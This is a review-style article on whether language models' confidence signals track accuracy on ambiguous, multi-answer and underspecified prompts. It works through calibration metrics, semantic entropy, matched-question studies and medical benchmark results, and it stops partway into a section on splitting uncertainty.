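# Whether a language model's confidence on ambiguous prompts tracks its reliability, and what a change in that confidence indicates

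## What confidence, reliability and ambiguity mean for a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks a token. These probabilities are one of several signs of the model's confidence in an answer. People who rely on models need such signs because a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers have mostly tested the signs on questions with one correct answer. When a prompt leaves something out, allows several good answers or asks about something people disagree on, it is less clear how confident the model should be, or even what would make an answer right.

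The question "Who played Spider-Man?" is ambiguous because Tobey Maguire, Andrew Garfield and Tom Holland have all played him in films, and the question does not name a film. Suppose a model answers "Tom Holland". If a user asks how sure it is and it replies "95%", that number is its *stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalized confidence. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can also compute *token-level confidence* for the words "Tom Holland", for example by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Because multiplication gives long answers low scores merely for being long, researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. *Sample agreement*, or consistency, is measured by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers mean the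 same thing. The model's behaviour can also show confidence. If it names an actor, as models commonly do, instead of asking which film the user means, it treats the question as settled. It could instead *abstain*, which covers declining to answer, pointing out that information is missing and asking for clarification.

These signals can differ. A model may state 95% confidence when the answer is Holland in only six of ten samples and Maguire in the other four. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can have good token-level confidence and poor stated confidence, or the reverse, and that users see only the text. It therefore recommends that every evaluation name the signal it tests. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes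 uncertainty, which describes the spread of possible answers to a question, from confidence, which applies to one particular answer. Much of the literature blurs the two. A *confidence shift* is a change in average confidence between two sets of prompts, or between two versions of a model on the same prompts.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is useful if it says something about reliability, that is, about how often the answers are right. *Calibration* is the match between the two. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80%. The usual summary of the mismatch is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

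ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them at a confidence of 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. It gets 42 of the first 60 right (70%), so the gap is 0.2. It gets 24 of the other 40 right (60%), so the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model in the example has an AUROC of only 0.55. If it stated 0.7 wherever it had stated 0.9, its ECE would drop to zero but its AUROC would not change. If it stated its overall accuracy, 0.66, every time, its ECE would again be zero and its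 AUROC would be 0.5. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on everything. That model has almost no calibration error, but its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to trust.

A model's confidence can also be badly calibrated and still help distinguish the problems it will solve from those it won't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each. On the 87 that survived an audit, the average stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was very poor, at 0.513, yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had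 rated at 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. Nine successes allow only a rough estimate, but a mathematician choosing where to spend computing time would still do better by using the stated probabilities.

Averages can also hide poor calibration on ambiguous prompts. A model might state 80% confidence on every question in a batch that is half clear and half unclear, and get 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the unclear ones right. Its ECE would be zero because it is right 80% of the time overall, but it would be overconfident by 15 points on the unclear half. A good calibration score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unclear prompts, unless someone has scored them separately.

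### Entropy over words and over meanings

*Entropy*, a more refined measure than sample agreement, describes how spread out a probability distribution is. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes, and is zero when one outcome is certain. Entropy is misleading when applied directly to sentences, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the answers are instead "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", with the same probabilities, the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, even though the model gives Paris a combined probability of 0.9.

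*Semantic entropy* is entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, so different wordings of one answer don't count as different answers. The method samples several answers to a question, and a second, smaller model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and calculates entropy from the totals. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group with a probability of 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

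Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model, with ten samples per question. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. They note that it catches only wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change from one sample to the next. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, so its semantic entropy will be low.

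If ten samples for the Spider-Man question name Holland five times, Maguire four times and Garfield once, the entropy is 0.94, the same as for Paris, Rome and London. The model does not know the answer in the French case, but here it may know all three actors and give different names because the question is ambiguous. We cannot tell these two cases apart from the entropy alone. A model that names Holland all ten times has an entropy of zero, even though the question is just as ambiguous.

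### Where uncertainty comes from, and what "correct" means

Such differences are traditionally described with two terms. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more training or a reference work can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the question or the world, and would remain even if the model knew everything relevant. Unclear prompts do not fit neatly into either category. Liu and colleagues class them as aleatoric because even a perfect model could not answer "What is the capital of this country?" Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that uncertainty about what a user wants is neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic. Their view seems more accurate, since asking a user which film they had in mind can resolve uncertainty that more training cannot.

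A more practical way to classify uncertainty is by what would remove it. In *input ambiguity*, the prompt has several readings, and a clarification would settle which one the user means. In *answer ambiguity*, the prompt is clear but has several valid answers, so no clarification would leave only one. People also disagree on some questions because their values differ, and neither clarification nor more knowledge may bring agreement. Each kind needs its own rule for what counts as correct.

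| Kind of question | Example | What counts as correct | What confidence should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with one answer | "What is the capital of France?" | The one right answer | Match the chance of being right |
| Input ambiguity | "Who played Spider-Man?" | Asking which film the user means | Fall for any single answer given without asking |
| Answer ambiguity | "Name an actor who has played Spider-Man." | Any one valid answer | Stay high if the model knows a valid answer, even when samples differ |
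| Disagreement about values | "Is it wrong to eat meat?" | No single answer; the reference is the spread of human judgements | Follow the share of people who would agree |

Whether a model's confidence is too high or too low can depend on the rule for judging its answers correct. Suppose half of the people who ask who played Spider-Man have a Tom Holland film in mind, and the model answers "Tom Holland" with a stated confidence of 95%. If a correct answer must fit what the user meant, the model is right half the time and 95% is far too high. If it only has to name someone who has played the part, the model is always right and 95% is slightly too low. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of matched questions which found that input ambiguity lowers measured uncertainty, applies a stricter rule. It counts any committed answer to an underspecified question as wrong, even if it matches what the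 user meant, and only a request for clarification as right. This rule fits best when no reading stands out. When there are few readings, as with Spider-Man, listing all three actors with their films would serve the user just as well as a request for clarification.

For answer ambiguity, the same study counts any valid answer as correct. For example, a model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may name either. The standard advice to abstain when uncertainty is aleatoric is wrong for such questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give this advice and count questions with several valid answers as aleatoric, but a user who asks for an example of a desert animal wants an answer. Each animal has a low probability because there are many of them, yet the probability that the model's answer is right can be close to one.

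The hardest case is when people disagree about the answer. Evaluations usually treat the majority's answer as correct, and *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) shows that this can penalise a model for predicting the disagreement accurately. If people split 60 to 40 on every question in a test and a model predicts this split perfectly, its favoured answer always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is 60%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4. To reduce its ECE to zero, the model would have to express certainty on questions where 40% of people disagree with the majority.

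One repair, used in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), is to keep ECE but compare each prediction with the answer of one annotator drawn at random. Predictions made with 60% confidence should then match that annotator 60% of the time. The paper adds scores that penalise any difference between the model's probabilities and the full distribution of annotators' answers. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to the whole approach because the share of people who give an answer is not the probability that the answer is right. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time, so 60% confidence in the majority's answer would be much too low.

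The objection holds for matters of fact, where errors can cancel out. A moral question has no agreed fact for errors to cancel around, so the spread of judgements is the appropriate reference. A model that matches this spread is well calibrated about opinion, but calibration scores do not show whether a model ought to mirror opinion.

### The baseline on clear questions

To tell how much overconfidence ambiguity causes, one needs to know how much there is without it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as school science.

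The group wrote a test called LifeEval to isolate difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, and it outputs a predicted age at death and the probability that this prediction falls within a set number of years of the truth. Actuarial tables supply the real probability. The models' average stated probability was 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, where the true figure was 92.0%, and 34.2% for a margin of one year, where the true figure was 9.6%.

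In LifeEval, reliability fell by 82 points as the task got harder, while stated confidence fell by 46. Confidence fell too little, which is different from rising as reliability drops, and a single ECE figure cannot distinguish the two patterns. The shortfall may not need a special explanation. Michael and colleagues note that people show the same "hard-easy effect", and that any noisy signal of accuracy will produce it, since noise pulls estimates toward the middle.

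On LifeEval, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Later models differ just as widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which rewards both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than guessing. The paper concludes that the most accurate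 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, is not the best calibrated, but this rests on a difference too small to show in three decimals. Its broader point, that decent accuracy can go with terrible calibration, is well supported.

*ConfidenceBench* includes a category of questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models lowered their stated confidence to 25%, the right figure for a pure guess, and answered correctly somewhat more often than that. So stated confidence can fall a long way when a question is plainly unanswerable. Like unclear prompts, these questions leave the model without information it needs, but their wording is clear and the model lacks only knowledge. A detail missing from the wording may be harder to detect.

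### Stated against token-level confidence

Two early studies gave opposite answers about which confidence signal to trust. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested chat models because there were signs that training on human feedback had made their token probabilities less well calibrated. It found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE). For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the model's own probabilities. However, token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so the study estimated them from ten samples per question. For those models, it was therefore comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples.

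*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found instead that token probabilities matched correctness better than stated confidence did. The study asked four models to label each answer "certain" or "uncertain", and compared those labels with ones made by applying a threshold to token probabilities. The score was the share of answers on which confidence and correctness agreed. Llama 2 scored 0.725 with token probabilities and 0.451 with its stated labels. However, the study set the threshold using separate questions from the same dataset, and the stated labels had no similar adjustment. The threshold also labelled 88% of Llama 2's answers uncertain. Since the model was right only 30% of the time, calling every answer uncertain would have scored 0.704. Token probabilities had a clearer advantage for ChatGPT, scoring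 0.674, against 0.525 for stated labels and 0.577 for calling every answer uncertain.

Ni and colleagues used Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 count that found ambiguities in 56% of the collection's test questions, so some of what looks like overconfidence on ordinary questions may be a failure to deal with ambiguous ones.

A more recent experiment suggests that the old disagreement had no general answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, giving 20 settings. In each setting, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgment of whether the answer was right fixed. They varied only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. One version used just the question, and another used the full prompt that had produced the answer,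 which asked for a best guess and a probability.

The average token-level confidence in the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. Token-level confidence also ranked the answers differently. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. By AUROC, stated confidence was therefore the better signal on average after the bare question, and token-level confidence was better after the full prompt. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only statistically significant changes, and the count was the same by ECE. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, while the choice of ECE formula, a common concern in this field, made little difference.

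Stated confidence also had problems in Kim and Kang's tests. When they supplied an answer and let the model write only the probability, it gave a correct answer just 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted spelling of a correct answer with the standard one raised confidence by 0.114. The main models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and the answers were short, but the surrounding text also affected confidence in models with up to 72 billion parameters. This complicates work on ambiguity, because making a prompt unclear means changing its words, and changing the words around an answer can by itself change token-level confidence.

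The language of the prompt can also affect how stated confidence compares with token-level confidence. Grimbly tested seven open models on AfriMMLU, exam questions translated by humans into 16 African languages. In those languages, the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token-level confidence, while in English the two were nearly equal. The two measures came from separate prompts, which led to the same choice on only 73% of the African-language questions, but stated confidence still had the higher error where the choices agreed. The gap was small on a second benchmark, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. These results suggest that a comparison made in English may not hold in other languages, but they don't establish that stated confidence is worse in general.

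A standard correction to the confidence scores reduced the token-level expected calibration error (ECE) in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it did not make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stayed at 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English. A model that had to abstain until its error rate was as low as in English could answer fewer than 8% of the questions, with or without the correction.

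Part of that gap reflects difficulty, since the models were right only half as often in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest tenth of the English questions, the English AUROC fell to 0.54, below the figure for the African languages. Most of the gap remained when Grimbly compared the languages at equal English difficulty, but the models still found the African-language questions harder at almost every level, so the study could not establish how much of the remaining gap was due to weaker confidence. Comparisons of clear and unclear prompts have the same problem, because a prompt that lacks a detail is also harder to answer correctly.

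## Matched questions with and without the missing detail

Comparing questions that differ in little else can show how a missing detail affects a model's confidence. *Why Don't You Know?* does this with 539 sets of three questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third lacks a detail that anyone would need to answer it. All three are on the same topic. If the unclear questions came from a different source, a drop in confidence might only mean that their subjects were more obscure.

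### Three versions of each question

The work started from 592 questions that each came with a list of valid answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote them. For the first version, it received one answer from the list and added a clue that ruled out the others. For the second, it asked for a single example, so that any answer on the list would be correct. For instance, "Name countries in Europe" became "What is a country in Europe?" For the third, it took a question with one answer, removed one detail, and wrote a clarifying question that would bring the detail back. In one example from its instructions, the original question names three European tournaments and asks which football club was the first to win all three. The unclear version only says "those tournaments", and the clarifying question asks which three the user means.

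Graduate students in machine learning and language processing checked every version. They looked up the answers to the single-answer questions and made sure each had only one reading. They accepted 497 of these as written, edited 67 and rejected 28. They edited only 48 of the questions with several answers and rejected one, but they edited 218 of the unclear questions and rejected 26. When GPT-5's instructions didn't limit its cuts, it often left little more than "Who said that?", and the students did not accept questions this empty. When its instructions did limit the cuts, it tended to leave in too much context or write a confusing clarifying question. The students also checked that the clarifying question would make the original fully answerable.

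Some of the unclear questions may still be odd. The Juventus example reads like a sentence taken from a conversation, unlike "Who played Spider-Man?", which is a complete question that people ask. A reference to "those tournaments" is a more obvious sign that something is missing, so a model that overlooks it has arguably made a worse mistake.

The versions also differ in difficulty, even though they share a topic. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got 69% of the single-answer questions right and 76% of those with several valid answers. Each model's answers were similar in length across the three versions, though, so length alone cannot explain differences in token-level confidence.

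### How well confidence ranks the answers

The main experiments used five models: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Gemma 3 12B from Google, Qwen 2.5 14B from Alibaba, and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI. The numbers before "B" give the size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The paper compares 16 ways of measuring confidence, which belong to four families:

- Token-probability methods include *sequence probability*, the product of the probabilities of an answer's tokens.
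- Consistency methods measure sample agreement. One of them, the *degree matrix*, averages how similar the sampled answers are to one another.
- Hybrid methods use both kinds of information. Semantic entropy is one. Another is *semantic density*, which measures how much of the probability of the sampled answers lies close in meaning to the model's main answer.
- For stated confidence, the researchers gave the model its own finished answer along with the question and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

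The main score is the *prediction rejection ratio*, which measures how much accuracy improves as one discards the least confident answers first. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 means discarding every wrong answer before any right one. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the answers. The table shows one method from each family, averaged over the five models.

| Method | Single-answer questions only | With several-answer questions added | With unclear questions added | With both added |
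|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Degree matrix | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All four methods got worse when the researchers mixed the unclear questions in with the single-answer ones. The score fell from 0.611 to 0.422 for stated confidence, from 0.580 to 0.438 for sequence probability, and from 0.644 to 0.427 for semantic density. These scores measure how useful confidence is for picking out good answers. They can fall whether confidence itself rises, falls or stays the same, so the first pair does not mean that confidence dropped from 61% to 42%.

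Results varied a lot between models. With unclear questions in the mix, stated confidence was the best of the 16 methods for Qwen (0.528) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.530). The paper concludes that stated confidence is particularly good at detecting unclear input and generally improves with model size. GPT-4.1 is an exception. On single-answer questions, its stated confidence scored 0.855, far ahead of the next best method at 0.605. With unclear questions added, it dropped to 0.305, and twelve of the other fifteen methods did better. GPT-4.1's stated confidence was very good at detecting gaps in its factual knowledge, but this did not carry over to detecting unclear questions.

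A smaller test covered two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Their token probabilities are not available, so the test compared only stated confidence and four measures of sample agreement. When unclear questions were added to the single-answer ones, the score for stated confidence fell least on both models, from 0.625 to 0.577 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.387 for GPT-5.6. Scores for sample agreement fell more. The degree matrix, for example, dropped from 0.623 to 0.202 for GPT-5.6. If these two models are typical, a recent model's stated confidence is a better warning of an unclear question than the agreement among its samples, though neither is a strong one.

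### When several answers are right

Questions with several valid answers weakened the link between confidence and reliability about as much as unclear questions did, but for the opposite reason, since they make good answers look doubtful. If a model splits its probability equally among 20 valid desert animals, the sequence probability of "camel" is only 5%. With N equally likely answers, the usual uncertainty score (the negative logarithm of the probability) is log N, so it rises with the number of good answers the model can give. Agreement between samples falls as that number rises.

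Scores fell most on the two largest models. On Llama 3.3 70B, adding these questions cut sequence probability's score from 0.707 to 0.206. But four of the 16 methods scored slightly better on Llama 3.1 8B, and seven did on Qwen. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that small models may have learned only one valid answer and keep giving it, while larger ones have learned several and spread their probability over them. That would be a problem for anyone who uses these signals to find gaps in a model's knowledge, because learning more valid answers would lower its measured confidence.

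The explanation works less well for stated confidence, because a model judging one finished answer has no need to divide its confidence among the alternatives. Yet stated confidence fell even further. On Llama 3.3 70B it went from 0.764 to 0.076, and its AUROC dropped to 0.519, hardly better than guessing. Asking for the probability that "your guess is correct" may suggest to the model that there is a single right answer, and that an example such as "camel" might not be it.

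In practice, users ask an unsorted mix of all three kinds of question. On that mix, stated confidence had the lowest average of the four methods in the table, although it came second on the single-answer questions. Testing only clear questions would therefore have been a poor guide to which signal to use.

### How one reading produces high confidence

It may seem strange that a model can be confident in an answer to a question that has no single answer. The arithmetic is simple, though. The probability of an answer depends on how likely the model is to take the question in a certain sense, and on how likely it is to give that answer once it has done so:

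P(answer) = Σ P(reading) × P(answer given that reading)

Suppose a model has a 0.95 probability of taking "Who played Spider-Man?" to be about the most recent films, and a 0.98 probability of naming Tom Holland when it does. "Tom Holland" then has a probability of at least 0.93. If we sample ten answers, nine or ten of them will probably name Holland, so sample agreement is high and semantic entropy is close to zero. These calculations don't take into account what the user meant. If the model overrates the recent-films reading, the error affects every signal computed from its answers.

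Now suppose the same model gets an unambiguous question about the cast of an obscure film. The model hasn't learned the answer, so it spreads its probability over many names, none above 0.2, and its sampled answers differ. Neither this answer nor the earlier one deserves much trust, but the model's confidence is low only for this one.

If a model instead gave each reading of the Spider-Man question its fair share of probability, its samples would name different actors and its token-level confidence would drop. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that some models settle on one reading while others switch between readings. It also reports that a model can be highly confident when it gives a vague reply that fits several readings, because each of those readings adds to the probability of the same words. The paper's examples make the mechanism plausible but don't show how much each pattern contributes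 to the loss of ranking accuracy.

A model that settles on one reading may still be able to identify the others. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often identify a query as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but don't reveal the ambiguity when they simply answer. One of its examples is "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because different actresses had the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. This may help explain why stated confidence sometimes does better than the other signals. The model reads the question again when it assesses an answer, which gives it another chance to detect that something is missing.

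The same study also gave the models documents retrieved for each query. Accuracy improved substantially on both ambiguous and clear questions, but the models became less likely to ask for clarification or point out that they needed more information. This fits the mechanism, because a passage about the 2014 film makes one reading of "Who played Annie?" much more prominent but provides no information about which version the user meant.

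### Too small a fall, or a rise?

*Why Don't You Know?* found less measured uncertainty on unclear questions than on clear questions that the model got wrong. The mechanism predicts this, but it does not show that removing a detail makes a model more confident, because confidence should be lowest on wrong answers to clear questions. Showing a rise would require higher confidence on unclear questions than on clear ones in general, or than on clear ones that the model answers correctly.

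The second comparison uses the paper's AUROC figures. With unclear questions mixed in, all 16 methods had AUROCs between 0.617 and 0.834 on all five models. The paper counts any committed answer to an unclear question as wrong, so the wrong answers in this mixture consist of those answers and mistakes on clear questions. Nearly all the right answers are to clear questions.

Gemma is the easiest model to work through because it answered every unclear question. It gave 372 right and 167 wrong answers to the clear questions, and 539 answers to the unclear ones, which makes 706 wrong answers in all. The AUROC for the mixture is the weighted average of two comparisons, right answers against clear mistakes and right answers against unclear questions. For sequence probability, the first was 0.778 and the mixture came to 0.710, so the second, A, follows:

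0.710 = (167/706) × 0.778 + (539/706) × A, which gives A ≈ 0.69

If we pick a correctly answered clear question and an unclear question at random, Gemma has the higher sequence probability on the clear one about 69% of the time. A figure below 50% would mean that confidence was usually higher on the unclear question. The same calculation gives about 71% for stated confidence and 65% for both the degree matrix and semantic density. Gemma's confidence on unclear questions tends to fall between its confidence on right answers and on mistakes.

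To extend the comparison to all the clear questions, right and wrong together, we would also need to know how often a wrong answer to a clear question gets more confidence than an answer to an unclear one. The paper's results imply that this happens less than half the time. But even if it happened only one time in ten, answers to clear questions would still get the higher confidence slightly more often than answers to unclear ones. This is good evidence that Gemma's confidence falls when a detail is missing, and that it falls too little. It does not support the more alarming claim that confidence rises as reliability drops. These scores pool the questions and do not compare each unclear version with its own clear version, so confidence may still rise on some individual questions when the detail is missing.

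How far confidence should fall depends on how answers to unclear questions are scored. Under the paper's strict rule, the accuracy of committed answers to unclear questions is zero, so any confidence in them is too high. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) also compared clear prompts with versions that left out the thing the question was about, but under its milder rule some answers to the unclear versions could still count as right. Among the questions the models attempted, the error rate was 39.1% for the clear versions and 52.0% for the unclear ones. In 469 cases a model answered both versions of a question, and 97 of those answers went from right to wrong while 20 went from wrong to right. On those pairs, a calibrated model would have lowered its confidence by about 16 points on average, much less than the strict rule requires.

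### Whether the models ask

The models in *Why Don't You Know?* almost never responded with a clarifying question. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 19 of the 539 unclear questions (3.5%), Qwen for four (0.7%) and Gemma for none. A reply that contained both a clarifying question and an answer counted as an answer.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The paper calls the replies uninstructed because nobody told the models whether to ask for clarification, but the prompt required one short sentence and included the instruction "Provide only the answer". A person given that instruction might also guess. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the unclear prompts, with a range of 31.7% to 35.9% across models. They answered 98.3% of the full prompts, so a missing detail can change what a model does, even though about two thirds of the unclear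 prompts still got a direct answer.

The low rates of clarification requests help the research. When a model asks for clarification, it gives no answer whose confidence can be measured. If it asks mainly when it is unsure, the remaining answers will look more confident than the full set would have. Very few cases in the matched questions dropped out for this reason.

### Vague cues and removed answers in medical questions

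Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, studied a related problem in medicine. They gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and asked them to choose an option and state their confidence. In one experiment they added a note to each question. The mildest note said that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis and advised caution. In the other experiment they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as the right answer.

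Besides accuracy and stated confidence, they measured the *unsafe confident error rate*, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly with confidence above a threshold they set at 0.8. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, average stated confidence and the unsafe confident error rate as percentages.

| Model | Original question | Strongest note added | Right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
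| GPT-5 | 82.8 / 80.9 / 3.4 | 83.6 / 79.8 / 2.8 | 19.2 / 69.1 / 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 / 90.9 / 18.0 | 80.4 / 89.5 / 13.0 | 38.2 / 86.3 / 42.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6 / 90.1 / 24.8 | 68.2 / 86.0 / 16.2 | 36.8 / 87.1 / 42.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0 / 90.8 / 22.2 | 75.0 / 89.5 / 21.2 | 15.6 / 97.0 / 82.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 / 98.7 / 49.8 | 49.6 / 97.1 / 49.2 | 23.8 / 99.8 / 76.0 |

Adding the notes hardly changed accuracy and lowered confidence by between one and four points. This doesn't match the abstract, which says that accuracy degrades as uncertainty increases while confidence fails to follow. The notes were misleading, because every question was still complete and the models could still answer it as well as before. Tahermazandarani and colleagues see the small change in confidence as a failure to take in the signs of uncertainty, but a calibrated model that was not misled by the note would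 have kept the same confidence. GPT-5, whose confidence was already close to its accuracy, roughly did this. The other four models were overconfident both with and without the notes.

The notes did reduce unsafe confident errors, from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o mini. The study concludes that such wording does not meaningfully improve behaviour, which seems too harsh given that the notes removed about a third of GPT-4o mini's most dangerous errors.

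Removing the right option had much larger effects. As with the matched questions, the three GPT models' confidence fell, but by far too little to match the drop in accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 64 points and its confidence by 12. For GPT-4o the drops were 40 and 5 points, and for GPT-4o mini 34 and 3.

On the two small open models, stated confidence went up while accuracy collapsed. It rose from 90.8% to 97.0% for Llama 3 and from 98.7% to 99.8% for Mistral. Taken at face value, this is the stronger pattern, in which confidence rises as reliability drops. There are several reasons for not leaning on it too heavily:

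- The instructions changed together with the options, because the second prompt had to explain the new choice. The wording alone may have moved the numbers.
- The average includes the cases in which the model chose "Insufficient information". High confidence is appropriate there, because that choice was right.
- Llama's figures do not add up. The study reports that 82.8% of its answers were confident errors, but also that only 79.8% of its answers were errors of any kind.
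- Mistral's rise is about one point, in a model that was stating nearly 100% whatever the question.

Llama's token-level confidence also differed greatly from its stated confidence. When the correct option was removed, it gave its chosen option an average probability of 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Its stated confidence in the same choices was 97.0%.

A more basic problem with treating this experiment as a test of missing information is that the clinical question was intact and only the list of options was defective. A model that worked out the correct diagnosis but could not find it in the list had to pick either a wrong diagnosis or a false statement that the information was insufficient. This may partly explain why GPT-5, the most accurate model on the original questions, did so badly.

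*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a more accurate replacement, "None of the other answers is correct," and its instructions mentioned that one option might say so. It tested newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They chose a wrong diagnosis on 6% to 18% of 100 questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and on 25% to 41% of 200 questions from MedMCQA, the collection on which GPT-5 had been wrong 81% of the time. The models, the wording and the hint all differ between the two studies, so we cannot tell which of them explains the lower error rate. Afrasyab recorded the models' choices but not their confidence.

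Afrasyab also ran a test that comes closer to omitting a detail, deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checking whether the model noticed. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the share of confident, definitive replies ranged from 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models, which were free to reply at length, did much better than on the matched questions, where they almost never asked for the missing detail. But the results depend on the grader. In a sample of 50 replies, four AI judges found that 66% to 84% responded appropriately to the missing information, while two independent clinicians put the share at 52% and 70%. The deletions were also crude. Afrasyab, a physician, reviewed the 33 prompts behind that sample and found that 24 broke off mid-word, a clue that no real omission would give, and 14 could still be answered as they stood.

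## Questions with several valid answers

Some fully specified questions have more than one valid answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) compare two questions about diabetes. Insulin is the only correct answer when the question is which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks. When the question is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible, though not equally likely. If a model's sampled answers to the second question name three different drugs, the variation may reflect either a lack of knowledge or good knowledge of the valid options.

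On the matched questions, the usual signals were weaker when a question had several valid answers. Tomov and colleagues offer a proof that explains why, and it covers every signal computed from the spread of a model's answers. But they define a model's error in an unusual way, so the proof's relevance depends largely on whether a user would care about error in that sense.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

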